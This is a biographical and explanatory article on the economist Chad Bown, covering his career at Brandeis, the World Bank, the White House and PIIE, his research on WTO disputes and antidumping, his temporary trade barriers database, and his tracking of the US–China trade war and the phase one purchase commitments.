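# Chad Bown: A Trade Economist's Career in Universities, Government and the Peterson Institute

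## Education, Brandeis and the early research on trade disputes

Chad P. Bown is an American economist who studies the rules governments set for trade with one another and what happens when they break them. He is the Reginald Jones Senior Fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a think tank in Washington, DC. He has also taught at Brandeis University, worked at the World Bank and served in two US administrations. He has hosted the podcast *Trade Talks* since 2017, with the journalist Soumaya Keynes as co-host for the first four years. *Curriculum Vita* (Bown, 2026) gives the following dates for his main posts.

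| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2011 | Brandeis University | Assistant professor; associate professor with tenure from 2005; professor from 2010 |
| 2004–05 | Brookings Institution | Okun-Model Visiting Fellow (then non-resident fellow until 2010) |
| 2007–08 | World Trade Organization, Geneva | Visiting scholar |
| 2009–16 | World Bank | Senior economist; lead economist from 2013 |
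| 2010–11 | White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) | Senior economist for international trade and investment |
| 2016– | PIIE | Senior fellow; Reginald Jones Senior Fellow from 2018 |
| January 2024–January 2025 | US Department of State | Chief economist, on leave from PIIE |

### The rules behind the research

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is a 1947 treaty in which governments promised to keep their tariffs, or taxes on imports, at or below negotiated ceilings. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered and extended the treaty's rules since 1995. A member must normally charge every other member the same tariff on the same good, but the rules allow exceptions.

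For much of his academic career, Bown studied trade remedies, which are import restrictions that a government may impose under set conditions. An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on imports that the importing government judges to be unfairly cheap and harmful to a domestic industry. A countervailing duty offsets a subsidy that a foreign government has paid to its producers. Both duties target particular exporting countries. A safeguard is a temporary restriction that a government may impose when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry, without having to find that the imports are unfair. In principle, it applies to imports from all countries. Export controls, which Bown began studying much later, limit the sale of specified goods, software or technology to foreign buyers, usually on national security grounds.

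A government that believes another has broken the rules can file a complaint. If talks between the two fail, a panel of outside experts rules on the case. A losing government then has time to change its policy. If it refuses, the complainant may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. The loser does not pay damages for harm already done. Under the GATT, as Bown (2004) explained in *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement*, either government could veto the process at any step. The WTO abolished the veto and added an appeal stage, which stopped functioning at the end of 2019. Bütler and Hauser, in *The WTO Dispute Settlement System*, noted that a complainant still may not impose sanctions while the case is running, so the system does not deter every new barrier. They nevertheless expected fewer barriers than under the GATT, because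 the complainant can now force a decision.

### From Bucknell to Brandeis

Bown did not know what a tariff was when he arrived at Bucknell University in Lewisburg, Pennsylvania, in the fall of 1990, according to a profile in Bucknell Magazine (2026). A year abroad as a young teenager had given him an interest in international affairs. He joined a residential program, later returned to it as a junior fellow, and helped organize events that explained current world affairs to other students. Speaking of his professors, he told the magazine that he "wanted to get a Ph.D. in economics and be just like them." He spent semesters in London, Tours and Bremen, and graduated in 1994 in economics and international relations. That summer he worked as a research assistant at the US Agency for International Development.

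Bown then went to graduate school at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he earned a master's degree in 1996 and a doctorate in 1999. A Mellon Foundation fellowship in international trade and development supported his 1997–98 dissertation year, and his department twice gave him its prize for outstanding teaching assistants.

Brandeis, in Waltham, Massachusetts, hired Bown in 1999 for a joint post in its economics department and its International Business School. He began with the introductory course, Principles of Economics, and went on to teach trade policy and trade disputes to undergraduates, business students and doctoral students. Students at the business school voted him teacher of the year twice, and in 2001 he won a university-wide teaching award. In the fall of 2006, he taught a course on globalization with the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, according to *Prof.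 Chad Bown*, a profile from the World Trade Institute in Berne.

He expected to stay for life. But his year at Brookings introduced him to policy work in Washington, and his research year took him to the WTO, whose disputes he had been studying. He and his students were also building a public database of antidumping cases, which later led to his move to the World Bank.

### What makes a losing government open its market

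Bown's 2004 article on dispute settlement tried to find out what makes governments remove import barriers that a panel in Geneva has declared illegal, since the panel cannot remove them itself. He compared the fear of retaliation with the stigma of defying a ruling, which could weaken a government's position when it brings its own complaints or wants something in the next round of negotiations.

Bown already had a theoretical reason to expect a complainant's size to matter. In *The Economics of Trade Disputes, the GATT's Article XXIII* (2002), he had modeled why governments violate the agreement even though it offers them legal ways to adjust their trade policy. In his bargaining framework, a large complainant that retaliates hurts the defendant and helps itself, because its tariff pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive. A small country's tariff does not move world prices. It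 may still cause the defendant some trouble, but the threat is weaker because the small country gains nothing from carrying it out.

For the test he assembled 174 disputes over import barriers that governments began and finished between 1973 and 1998. There were 20 defendants and 36 complainants, and nearly half the cases concerned fruit, vegetables or processed food. He left out nine cases in which a panel had cleared the defendant. Consistent records of how each barrier changed did not exist for so many countries and years, so Bown measured success by trade:

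ln(imports three years after the dispute ended) − ln(imports in the year before it began)

where the imports are the defendant's purchases of the disputed product from the complainant. His measure of the power to retaliate was the share of the defendant's total exports that the complainant bought. The regressions also allowed for income growth in the defendant country, for the complainant's sales of the same product elsewhere, and for the growth of other trade between the pair. Fuller versions added the identity of the defendant, the type of barrier and the sector.

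With those controls in place, each extra percentage point of export share was associated with 2.3 to 3.0 percent more growth in the disputed imports. Across a ten-point difference, that compounds to imports roughly 26 to 35 percent higher. Bown found no statistically significant difference between the effect for the United States and the effect for other complainants, though he had suspected that the United States, the most vocal user of retaliatory threats, might account for the whole pattern. He also found no significant difference between GATT and WTO cases.

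The evidence for stigma was weaker. A guilty verdict won by a complainant other than the United States, the European Union, Japan or Canada was associated with more imports in the simplest regressions, though only at the 10 percent significance level, and the result faded once he controlled for the type of barrier. He concluded that the legal reforms of 1995 might have had little economic effect on how disputes end. This partly conflicted with earlier work by Henrik Horn, Petros Mavroidis and Håkan Nordström, who had found that the value of a country's trade and the diversity of its partners largely explained how often it filed complaints, without reference to power. Both findings can be true because he studied the outcomes of disputes rather than how often countries file them.

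The evidence has weaknesses. The fullest regression explained only 38 percent of the variation, which Bown attributed largely to missing data on domestic politics in the disputed industries. A complainant that buys much of a country's exports is often also its neighbor or ally, and the controls can only partly separate the effect of that closeness from the threat of retaliation. A rise in bilateral trade does not prove that a market has opened, because a defendant might satisfy a powerful complainant by buying more from it and less from other countries. Bown (2004), in *Trade policy under the GATT/WTO*, examined this possibility by tracking third countries' exports of the disputed products. Data on filed cases also exclude the violations that governments never commit because they fear a dispute.

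### Where blocked exports go

In March 2002 the United States imposed a safeguard on steel. The European Union responded within weeks with its own restrictions, arguing that steel shut out of the American market would end up in Europe, perhaps as much as 15 million tonnes a year. Bown and Crowley (2007), in *Trade deflection and trade depression*, tested whether import restrictions divert exports to other markets in this way. Meredith Crowley, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, became Bown's most frequent co-author in this research.

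Their model has three countries with one firm in each. Every firm sells in all three markets, and each additional unit costs more to make than the last. If the United States puts an antidumping duty on Japan alone, the Japanese firm sells less there, its cost of making one more unit falls, and it ships more to Europe. Bown and Crowley call this trade deflection. If the duty falls on Europe alone, the European firm sells more of its output at home, where it crowds out Japanese goods. They call this trade depression. Both effects depend on rising costs. If an extra unit always cost the same, a firm would treat each market separately, and a duty in one would not affect sales in the others. A safeguard applies to both exporters at once, and in the model each then sends more to the other's market.

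They matched US trade remedies to Japan's exports of about 4,800 products to 37 other countries between 1992 and 2001. Japan suited the study because it sold about a quarter of its exports to the United States and was often the target of American antidumping duties, which covered 157 of these products during the period. The median duty on Japan, 37 percent, raised Japanese exports of the same product to the average third country by 5 to 7 percent. When the United States imposed the median duty on the third country instead, Japanese exports to that country dropped by 5 to 19 percent. The second range is wide because the two estimation methods used different samples. The sample behind the 19 percent estimate excluded China, Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, all substantial markets for Japan, because the method required macroeconomic data that were missing for them.

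Both effects varied widely between countries. Deflection was strongest toward the European Union (16 percent) and South Korea (20 percent), Japan's largest markets in the sample after the United States. Depression was strongest in India and China, which faced median American duties of 72 and 121 percent. Bown and Crowley put the fall in Japanese exports at 81 percent for India and 30 percent for China. These figures are changes in logarithms stated as percentages, and an exact conversion gives smaller but still large falls of about 56 and 26 percent.

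Japanese firms might simply have become cheaper producers, which would have raised their exports everywhere and prompted the American duty. To test this, Bown and Crowley checked whether a duty was correlated with exports in the year before it began. It was not, which makes deflection a more credible explanation.

Japanese exports to third countries fell by 55 to 70 percent after an American safeguard, whereas the model predicted a rise. The authors had less confidence in this estimate, because there were only five such safeguards in the period and some covered goods that Japan hardly exports, like brooms and lamb meat. The firm evidence concerns antidumping, so it doesn't directly apply to the steel episode, which was a safeguard case. The antidumping result may not generalize either. Crowley and Bown (2010), in *China's export growth and the China safeguard*, ran a similar test on American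 and European restrictions against China over the same decade and found no systematic evidence that Chinese exports surged into other markets.

### When a government falls back on temporary protection

If retaliation is what holds trade agreements together, one can ask when it will fail. An agreement with no outside enforcer lasts only while each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, and economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger set out the theory for tariffs in 1990. In their model a government that cheats enjoys a one-time gain, after which cooperation collapses and both sides charge high tariffs indefinitely. The agreement therefore holds if

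gain from cheating now ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × yearly loss once cooperation has ended

Here δ, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit received next year.

In an invented example, breaking a deal gains a country 10 now and costs it 2 a year from next year on. With δ at 0.9, the future cost is 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 18, which exceeds 10, so the deal holds. (A more impatient government, with δ at 0.8, would count the future cost as only 8 and would cheat.) If imports surge and the gain from cheating rises to 20, it exceeds the future cost of 18 and the deal breaks, unless the rules allow some temporary protection. If a permitted duty gives the government part of what it wants and cuts the remaining gain from cheating to, say, 15, cooperation survives. On this view, antidumping duties and safeguards can act as a safety valve for the agreement, even though they look like breaches of its spirit.

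A surge raises the temptation to increase tariffs because a large importer's tariff lowers the price that foreign sellers receive, and the importer saves that amount on every unit it buys. The saving is greatest when supply and demand are inelastic, meaning that sellers and buyers change their quantities little as prices move. But in the model, a sector whose imports swing widely has more to gain from future cooperation, so a surge of a given size there is less likely to require a higher tariff.

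In *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, Bown and Crowley (2013) were the first to test these predictions on changes in tariffs over time. The work began while Bown was at Brandeis, and its first version was a Chicago Fed working paper, *Self-enforcing Trade Agreements* (2009). They used data for 1997 to 2006 on American imports from 49 countries in 283 manufacturing industries to estimate the chance that the United States would impose a new antidumping duty on a given country and industry in a given year. For an average case, that chance is only 0.17 percent. The table shows the effect of raising each factor by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data.

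| Factor raised by one standard deviation | Chance of a new duty | Change from 0.17% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of imports in the previous year | 0.23% | +35% |
| Inelasticity of supply and demand | 0.32% | +88% |
| Usual volatility of import growth | 0.04% | −76% |

All three effects have the sign the theory predicts, and including safeguards in the count does not change this. The percentages look large because the starting point is so low; the largest absolute change is 0.15 percentage points.

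The first row on its own is weak evidence for Bagwell and Staiger's theory. The law already requires a government to find that imports have injured an industry before it imposes a duty, so duties should follow import surges under almost any theory. The other two rows are more distinctive evidence but less robust. Steel made up 1.3 percent of the observations but drew 26.7 percent of the antidumping duties. Once Bown and Crowley accounted separately for steel and chemicals, in regressions that also included industry size and concentration, the effect of inelasticity shrank to 22 percent. For the ten largest trading partners, the effect of volatility was no longer statistically significant under a stricter calculation of the margins of error. Politics mattered as well. Before Bown and Crowley controlled for steel and chemicals, a one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's employment nearly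 doubled the chance of protection.

The article also assumes that each sector is a separate game, in which a tariff on steel puts only cooperation in steel at risk. This is in tension with Bown's earlier findings, because his 2004 measure of retaliation included all of the defendant's exports. Bown and Crowley defended the narrower view by arguing that most retaliation threats under the WTO had covered small sets of goods.

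### Poor countries and the cost of a complaint

A dispute system that relies on retaliation is of little use to a country whose market is too small to make retaliation a threat. Of the 174 disputes in Bown's first study, the United States, the European Union and Canada brought 90. India brought nine and Brazil seven. Zimbabwe, which brought one, was the only African complainant.

Weak leverage is only part of the explanation. Bown noted that filing a complaint is cheap but litigating it is expensive, perhaps prohibitively so for some poor countries. A government may also hesitate to sue a country on which it depends for aid or military assistance. When a barrier hurts several exporters, each has a reason to wait for another to bring the case. In *Developing Countries as Plaintiffs and Defendants in GATT/WTO Trade Disputes*, Bown (2004) found that developing countries obtained more trade liberalization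 from the complaints they brought under the WTO than under the GATT, which suggests that the change of regime helped them. For disputes as a whole, however, he found that the move to the WTO made no robust difference.

One remedy Bown considered came from the economist Giovanni Maggi, who had argued in 1999 that a multilateral body could let countries pool their power, so that a complainant weaker than its opponent would not have to act alone. Bown thought the GATT and WTO had made too little use of this. In 2005 he and Bernard Hoekman wrote about the "missing" developing-country cases, and in 2009 the Brookings Institution Press published his book on the subject, *Self-Enforcing Trade: Developing Countries and WTO Dispute Settlement*.

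## The World Bank database and the White House post

In 2004 Bown suggested that the World Bank pay for a public record of how governments use antidumping duties. Bernard Hoekman, a trade economist then at the Bank, helped him get the money, and Brandeis also contributed. Bown and his students put the first version online in 2005 as the Global Antidumping Database. Bown writes in *Global Antidumping Database* that the database held details of cases, products and firms from more than a dozen countries, going back to the 1980s. The accompanying paper, Bown's *Global antidumping database version 1.0*, described it as a first attempt to assemble such information from governments' original documents.

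Until then, economists mostly had counts of new antidumping investigations, which the WTO published about twice a year based on its members' own reports. Developing countries had started using antidumping in the 1990s, but most detailed research covered rich countries because of the lack of data. No one could readily tell how much of a country's trade its duties covered, or how many old duties were still in force.

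### One case, from petition to removal

An antidumping case begins when a domestic industry petitions its government. The industry defines the product and tends to choose a definition that improves its chances. Bown (2011) explained in *The Great Recession and Import Protection* that the government usually agrees to investigate and decides within 30 to 90 days whether the case merits a preliminary duty. The final investigation can take as long as 14 to 18 months. If the government finds both unfairly low prices and harm to the industry, it sets a final duty, often at a different rate for each foreign firm. The duty should normally end after five years, following a review, but the government can renew it.

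For each case, the database lists the petitioners, the foreign producers, the product, the timing of each step and the resulting duty. Researchers can use the product codes to match a duty to import statistics and work out how much trade it affects. Information on removals lets them count the barriers in force as well as the new ones. In 2008 and 2009, for example, the European Union had to decide whether to lift its antidumping duties on Chinese footwear. It eventually renewed them, a decision that a count of new cases would have missed.

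Bown later added countervailing duties, safeguards and a special safeguard that WTO members could use against China until 2013. Because "antidumping" no longer described the contents, he called the larger collection the Temporary Trade Barriers Database. In May 2010 he moved it from a Brandeis web page to the World Bank's site.

### Watching for protection during the crisis

The financial crisis gave the project a more urgent use. Imports in eleven large economies fell from peak to low point by between 30 percent (in the European Union) and 49 percent (in South Africa). Many people feared a return to the trade barriers of the 1930s. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, promised not to impose new barriers for a year, but there was little current information for checking whether governments were complying.

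The Bank asked Bown for an update, then another, and then one every quarter, according to Bucknell Magazine. He and his assistants covered nine quarters, through the end of 2010. Their first release, in March 2009, showed that governments had opened 31 percent more antidumping investigations in 2008 than in 2007. This was the first public evidence of how much trade policy activity had increased.

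In July 2009 Bown estimated that new trade remedies since the start of 2008 affected at most 0.45 percent of the major G20 economies' imports, far too little to explain the collapse in trade. The database did not cover subsidies, ordinary tariff increases or "buy national" rules in stimulus programs, but most of these measures that other monitors had found dated from 2009 or later, after the collapse had begun.

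The quarterly work also showed that counting cases could mislead. India opened 39 antidumping investigations in the last quarter of 2008, but 29 of them concerned just three products, each imported from many countries. In the next quarter it opened only seven, but it also began five safeguard investigations and its first countervailing duty investigation. Bown therefore began to combine all the policies and count each product once, however many countries or types of duty were involved.

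### Leaving Brandeis for the White House

Bown joined the Bank's research department as a senior economist in 2009, on leave from Brandeis, which made him a full professor in May 2010 while he was away. Later that year he took a post at the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which required a second consecutive leave, the most Brandeis allowed. "He's a tenured full professor and we've lost him," the provost, Marty Krauss, said in Brandeis University's *Chad Bown named to senior post on president's Council of Economic Advisers*. His Brandeis appointment ended in 2011. Bown told Bucknell Magazine that he gave up tenure to be useful during the crisis.

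The CEA gives the president economic advice on domestic and international policy. In 2010 it had a chair and two members, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. Senior economists, staff economists, research assistants and a statistical office work under them. The chair during Bown's time was Austan Goolsbee, who took over in September 2010, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Economic Report of the President* (2011). Bown was one of six senior economists and covered international trade and investment.

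*Professor to work for White House*, an article in the Brandeis student newspaper The Justice, reports what Catherine Mann and Rachel McCulloch expected Bown's job to involve. Mann, a Brandeis economist who had held a similar post, said part of the CEA's task was to explain economic incentives to the rest of the government. McCulloch, who had written nine publications with Bown, said the staff had lacked anyone with extensive knowledge of trade policy. She expected the administration to need his help responding to political pressure for new import protection and reviving negotiations on free trade agreements. Bown declined to be interviewed because of his new position.

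His best-known story from the job is about the Fukushima nuclear disaster, which followed the earthquake and tsunami in Japan on March 11, 2011. By his account in Bucknell Magazine, the White House called him to the Situation Room within days to estimate how the damage might spread through supply chains and affect the American economy, which was still recovering from the financial crisis. He described it as the first big event to show that something so far away "could feed through supply chains and end up hurting the United States." The profile gives no figures from his analysis. The Council of Economic Advisers' 2011 annual report can't corroborate the episode because it went to Congress in February, before the disaster.

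### How far protection rose

*The Great Recession and Import Protection* came out in 2011, the year Bown's White House post ended. He edited the volume, which has a chapter on each of 11 economies that together bought nearly two-thirds of the world's merchandise imports. To avoid the problems he had found in counting cases, he used an international classification that sorts traded goods into about 5,000 categories. His main measure was

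share covered = imported categories with a temporary trade barrier in force / all imported categories

Bown found that this share rose by 25 percent between 2007 and 2009, to 2.7 percent of categories. Most of the increase came from developing economies, where coverage grew by 39 percent. Coverage grew by only 4 percent in the high-income economies, which had suffered the worst recessions.

These growth rates appear to be changes in logarithms, since the same table lists a fall of 288 percent for Mexico and a share cannot fall by more than 100 percent. Converted to ordinary percentages, the increases are about 28 percent overall and 48 percent for developing economies. Bown left Mexico out of the totals because in late 2008 it removed long-standing duties on hundreds of Chinese products, a step it had planned before the crisis. Including Mexico would have hidden the increase elsewhere.

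It is also unclear how much of the increase the crisis caused. Coverage in developing economies had been rising for years, and Bown calculated that the 1997–2007 trend alone would have brought the overall share to about 2.4 percent in 2009. Only 0.3 percentage points of the increase were above that trend. When he weighted products by import value, just three of the 11 economies, India, Canada and the United States, ended up above their trends.

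### Why it rose less than expected

A small increase is surprising only if past behavior pointed to a large one. Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Import protection, business cycles, and exchange rates*, used the database to estimate what governments would have done had they reacted to this recession as they had to earlier ones. They studied the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada and South Korea, each paired with 15 trading partners, in quarterly data from 1988 to 2010. (The EU data start in 1999.) For each pair they counted the product categories in which the importer opened a new trade remedy investigation. Their model has the form

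expected count = exp(a × currency appreciation + b × rise in unemployment + c × partner's growth + other terms)

where the first three factors come from the previous quarter, and the other terms are a time trend and a constant for each pair of economies. Because of the exponential, a given change in any factor multiplies the expected count by a fixed amount.

Before the crisis, all three factors mattered. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each.

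| Change | Typical size | Effect on products newly investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Importer's currency appreciates against the partner's | 15% | +33% |
| Importer's unemployment rate rises faster | 0.9 percentage points | +52% |
| Partner's economy grows more slowly | 3.5 percentage points | +60% |

One explanation for the last result comes from an earlier model of Crowley's, in which a struggling trading partner's firms lose sales at home and export more at low prices, which can prompt antidumping cases.

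In late 2008, unemployment was climbing and almost every trading partner was in trouble, so the model predicted a surge. Bown and Crowley compared its predictions with what happened from the last quarter of 2008 to the end of 2010.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Newly investigated products, predicted | 1,558 | 623 |
| Newly investigated products, actual | 94 | 84 |
| Share of non-oil imports, predicted upper limit | 15.4% | 14.0% |
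| Share of non-oil imports, actual | 0.9% | 1.9% |

A product counts once for each trading partner. For comparison, all the trade remedies in force in 2007 covered 2 to 3 percent of each economy's imports.

The predicted import shares are much less certain than they look. For the American figure, Bown and Crowley assumed that each predicted case would affect as much trade as the average actual case, $133.4 million. The average across all products and partners in their sample was only $30.2 million, which would lower the predicted share to about 3.5 percent. The gap in the number of products, which is more than sixteenfold, does not depend on this assumption.

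The model had some success with an earlier recession. Estimated on American data up to 2000, it predicted 989 newly investigated products between early 2001 and mid-2003, while the actual number was 1,209. But about 75% of those 1,209 came under investigation in a single quarter, mostly because of the steel safeguard, and the model did not predict that spike.

Bown and Crowley estimated the effects separately for the crisis period. Before the crisis, each extra percentage point of growth in a partner's economy was associated with 12 percent fewer products under investigation, but this relationship disappeared during the crisis. Governments stopped singling out partners with weak economies at a time when most of their partners were weak. The result held when Bown and Crowley controlled for falling imports, which could have made it harder for industries to prove injury.

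Exchange rates also helped. The dollar rose sharply at the start of the crisis but soon lost those gains, and both the dollar and the euro fell for much of 2009 and 2010. A cheaper currency makes imports more expensive, which weakens the demand for protection. The authors found no robust change in how governments responded to unemployment at home.

This does not explain why governments spared their weaker partners. In the 2011 volume, Bown had suggested possible reasons for the general restraint. WTO rules may have constrained governments, or governments may have relied on fiscal stimulus instead. Supply chains may also have weakened the lobby for protection, because many firms now both import and export. He did not claim to know which reason mattered most.

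### Lead economist at the Bank

After the White House, Bown returned to the Bank, which promoted him to lead economist in 2013. According to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he did research and advised developing countries' governments on trade policy during his seven years at the Bank. From 2011, he and Petros Mavroidis of Columbia Law School also ran an annual program in which scholars assessed WTO rulings from legal and economic perspectives.

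Bown kept extending the crisis research to poorer countries. In his 2012 column *Import protection update*, he covered 24 economies that produced more than 80 percent of world output, and concluded that emerging economies were behind the recent increase in protection among the G20. From 2014 to 2016 he also had a World Bank grant to collect data on non-tariff measures, such as product standards.

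In 2016 he published *Is the WTO Passé?* with Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger, whose theory he had tested with Crowley. Governments were increasingly negotiating preferential trade agreements, in which a few countries lower tariffs only for one another. After surveying the economic research, the three economists rejected the idea that the WTO had taken liberalization as far as it could and should now leave the rest to such agreements. They acknowledged the WTO's difficulties but argued that it deserved strong support, and recommended more caution about preferential agreements.

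Bown left the Bank that year for PIIE, where he later built public trackers of the US–China trade war. In June 2016 he published his last update of the database, with data through 2015. The trade economist Thomas Prusa came across a new version in 2021, after at least five years without one. In *Note from Tom Prusa on World Bank's Temporary Trade Barriers Database* (2021), he called the discovery "a total fluke," because older World Bank pages still linked to the 2015 data and described the project as discontinued. But he considered the database the most reliable and complete record of these barriers. Prusa knew the database well, having written the chapter on the United States in Bown's 2011 volume.

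José Signoret, a senior economist at the Bank, has led the more recent work, with Bown among the contributors. *Temporary Trade Barriers Database* (Bown, Cieszkowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that the Bank posted in March 2025, which covers 30 countries from the 1980s through 2024.

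## The Peterson Institute, the US–China trade war and the State Department

PIIE was founded in 1981 as the Institute for International Economics, under the economist C. Fred Bergsten, and in 2006 it was renamed after its chairman, the financier Peter G. Peterson. Foundations, companies and individual donors fund it. Its scholars publish under their own names and do not always agree, but most favor open trade, as Bown does. He joined in April 2016 and first worked on Britain's vote to leave the European Union. After Donald Trump's election, Trump's trade policy became his main subject for years. In August 2017 he started *Trade Talks*, originally a weekly podcast, with Keynes, who was then writing about trade for The Economist.

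### A record of the tariffs

In 2018 Bown and his PIIE colleague Melina Kolb began a public timeline of the trade war. He also kept a chart of the average tariffs that the United States and China charged on each other's goods. Like his World Bank database, these put scattered government decisions in one place. Announcements were a poor guide to policy. Bown (2021) wrote in *The US-China Trade War and Phase One Agreement* that the president's tweets often differed from White House announcements, which in turn differed from the policies that followed.

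The United States had taken many of its complaints about China to the WTO, filing 20 disputes against China between 2006 and January 2017 and 12 against all other members combined. The Trump administration let only two of the pending cases go forward. It relied instead on tariffs under American law, mainly Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. The table lists the main steps, taken from the timeline in Bown (2021), the journal version of the article.

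| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| July 6, 2018 | 25% on $34 billion of imports | 25% on $34 billion |
| August 23, 2018 | 25% on $16 billion | 25% on $16 billion |
| September 24, 2018 | 10% on $200 billion (25% from June 2019) | 5–10% on $60 billion |
| September 1, 2019 | 15% on $101 billion | Increases on part of a $75 billion list |
| February 14, 2020 | Halves the September 2019 tariffs | Halves the September 2019 tariffs |

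By January 2021 the average American tariff on Chinese goods had risen from 3.1 to 19.3 percent, and the average Chinese tariff on American goods from 8.0 to 20.7 percent. Meanwhile China cut its average tariff on goods from other countries from 8.0 to about 6 percent, which put American exporters at a further disadvantage. In 2020 China bought 18 percent less American lobster than in 2017, while its lobster imports from elsewhere rose by nearly 250 percent.

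Bown calculated the averages as

average tariff = sum over all products of (tariff on the product × its share of the exporting country's worldwide exports in 2017)

The fixed 2017 shares matter because a tariff high enough to stop imports of a product raises no revenue, so an average based on revenue would leave it out.

Even this measure leaves things out. When Bown added antidumping duties, the American average for the end of 2020 rose from 19.3 to 26.7 percent. In the other direction, the government exempted some products after companies asked for relief, often with refunds. It described many of them more narrowly than the published trade statistics do, so nobody could tell at the time how much trade was exempt. Bown estimated it afterward from the duties collected. For a product with a 25 percent tariff,

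share exempted = 1 − x / 25

where x is the rise in the average duty collected, in percentage points. A rise of 20 points would mean that a fifth of the imports were exempt. (The article's wording reverses the two extreme cases, x = 0 and x = 25, but the formula is right.) He found that exemptions covered about 4 percent of the affected imports at some point between 2018 and 2020, and cost the government about 9 percent of a potential $96 billion in revenue.

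Bown restarted the timeline in 2025, when Trump returned to office and raised tariffs again. On February 20, 2026, average tariffs were about 34 percent on Chinese goods and 31 percent on American goods, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate* puts the average on Chinese goods at 22.8 percent in August 2026. It divides customs revenue by imports, so the difference from the 34 percent figure doesn't measure how far tariffs fell.

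### What China promised to buy

The United States and China signed the phase one agreement on January 15, 2020. China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, and most of the tariffs stayed in place. Bown told Bucknell Magazine that he wanted an independent assessment of China's purchases before the presidential election. He published his phase one tracker from May 2020 to March 2022.

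Bown first had to settle what "additional" meant. The agreement used 2017 as its baseline, before tariffs cut trade in 2018 and 2019. According to Inside Trade's *Bown*, China had to exceed the 2017 level by $76.7 billion in 2020 and by $123.3 billion in 2021. Goods accounted for $63.9 billion of the first year's increase, and services for the rest. The agreement allowed the use of either country's official trade data. Because the two sets of data start from different baselines, Bown reported both.

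| Goods covered by the agreement, 2020 | US export data | Chinese import data |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 baseline | $95.1 billion | $109.2 billion |
| Promised increase | $63.9 billion | $63.9 billion |
| Target | $159.0 billion | $173.1 billion |
| Shortfall | 41% | 42% |

To judge progress during the year, he divided the annual target into monthly ones. He adjusted these to the seasonal pattern of 2017, because most American soybeans ship between September and December. The tracker carried a note that the monthly targets were illustrative and that China was bound only by the year-end total.

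In October 2020, Fortune (2020) wrote that the tracker was "widely hailed as the most authoritative benchmark" of China's compliance. Bown then estimated that China had met about a third of its goal for the year. Results for the full year differed widely by sector.

| Goods | Share of covered goods | Share of 2020 commitment met |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured | 70% | 57% |
| Agricultural | 22% | 82% |
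| Energy | 8% | 40% |

The pandemic explains only part of this. Aircraft sales were already falling in 2019 because regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. American car exports had dropped by more than a third after China imposed a retaliatory tariff in 2018. Tesla and BMW moved production for the Chinese market to China, so those exports did not return when China suspended the tariff. The energy industry warned the administration, reportedly only after the signing, that it lacked the capacity to meet its targets. Some successes also had little to do with the agreement. China bought more pork from many countries because African swine fever had killed much of its own herd.

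The agreement also left out 27 percent of American goods exports to China, and these did even worse. Bown pointed out that China had little incentive to buy them from the United States, since they did not count toward the purchases it had promised.

### "None" of the extra $200 billion

In February 2022 Bown published his results for the full two years. FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal* reported that China had bought 57 percent of the goods and services it had committed to buy. Lobosco's *China misses trade targets it promised to Trump* put the shortfall at more than $213 billion.

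These figures are the basis for his best-known finding, that China bought none of the additional exports. The shortfall of $213 billion was larger than the promised increase of $200 billion, so total purchases fell below the 2017 level. China had committed to buy about $500 billion, of which about $300 billion would only have matched two years of trade at the 2017 level, and it bought about $285 billion.

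China bought none of the additional US exports it had promised overall, but it did buy some of the additional farm goods. The farm target for 2020 was $33.4 billion, including a promised increase of $12.5 billion. A shortfall of 18 percent implies exports of about $27 billion, so China bought roughly half of the promised increase.

Bown also estimated that American exports to China would have been 19 percent higher without the trade war and the agreement. The estimate is less certain than the count of purchases, because nobody can observe how trade would have grown otherwise.

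The Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal with China turned out to be a huge, costly bust* (2022) quoted Bown's analysis of the purchases, in which he wrote that the agreement's only undisputed "historical" aspect was its failure. That same month, in an interview for The Diplomat's *Chad Bown* (2022), he said the agreement had probably played "a fairly important role" in relations between the two countries. He thought its biggest benefit was stopping the escalation, since neither side imposed new tariffs in 2020 or 2021. He also considered its provisions on intellectual property, technology transfer and financial services positive, though he said it would take longer to judge whether China was honoring them.

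### The officials who disputed his count

Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative who had negotiated the agreement, attacked the tracker before the Senate Finance Committee on June 17, 2020. Senator Ron Wyden had cited its results for the first four months, which were 56 percent of the target for manufactured goods and 38 percent for farm goods. Lighthizer called the method "childish" and "very, very failed."

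Bown later wrote that it was unclear what Lighthizer was criticizing. But the transcript, the Senate Finance Committee's *President's 2020 Trade Policy Agenda* (2021), shows that Lighthizer gave a reason. He said that buyers order farm goods at least six to eight weeks before shipment and that the agreement took effect only on February 14. March exports therefore reflected earlier decisions, and large new orders did not yet appear in the data. He preferred to combine exports with reported sales, and on that basis he expected China to reach its farm target or come "awfully close."

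His office and the Department of Agriculture used this method in October, less than two weeks before the election. They added unshipped orders to actual exports, removed double counting, and scaled up the result because the weekly sales reports cover only about 80 percent of farm exports. USTR's *Interim Report on Agricultural Trade between the United States and China* (2020) put purchases at $23.6 billion, or 71 percent of the annual target.

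Bown answered with a figure of 65 percent, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted in its own criticism of the official report. The two percentages are close but not directly comparable, because the officials compared exports and outstanding orders with the full-year target, while Bown compared exports through September with what China should have bought by then.

He also objected that the official estimate depended on projected sales and assumed prices, neither of which counted under the agreement. He added that it left out manufacturing and energy, which together made up 78 percent of the goods commitments and were doing much worse. By then the Census Bureau was publishing its own monthly figures for the covered exports, and they agreed with his.

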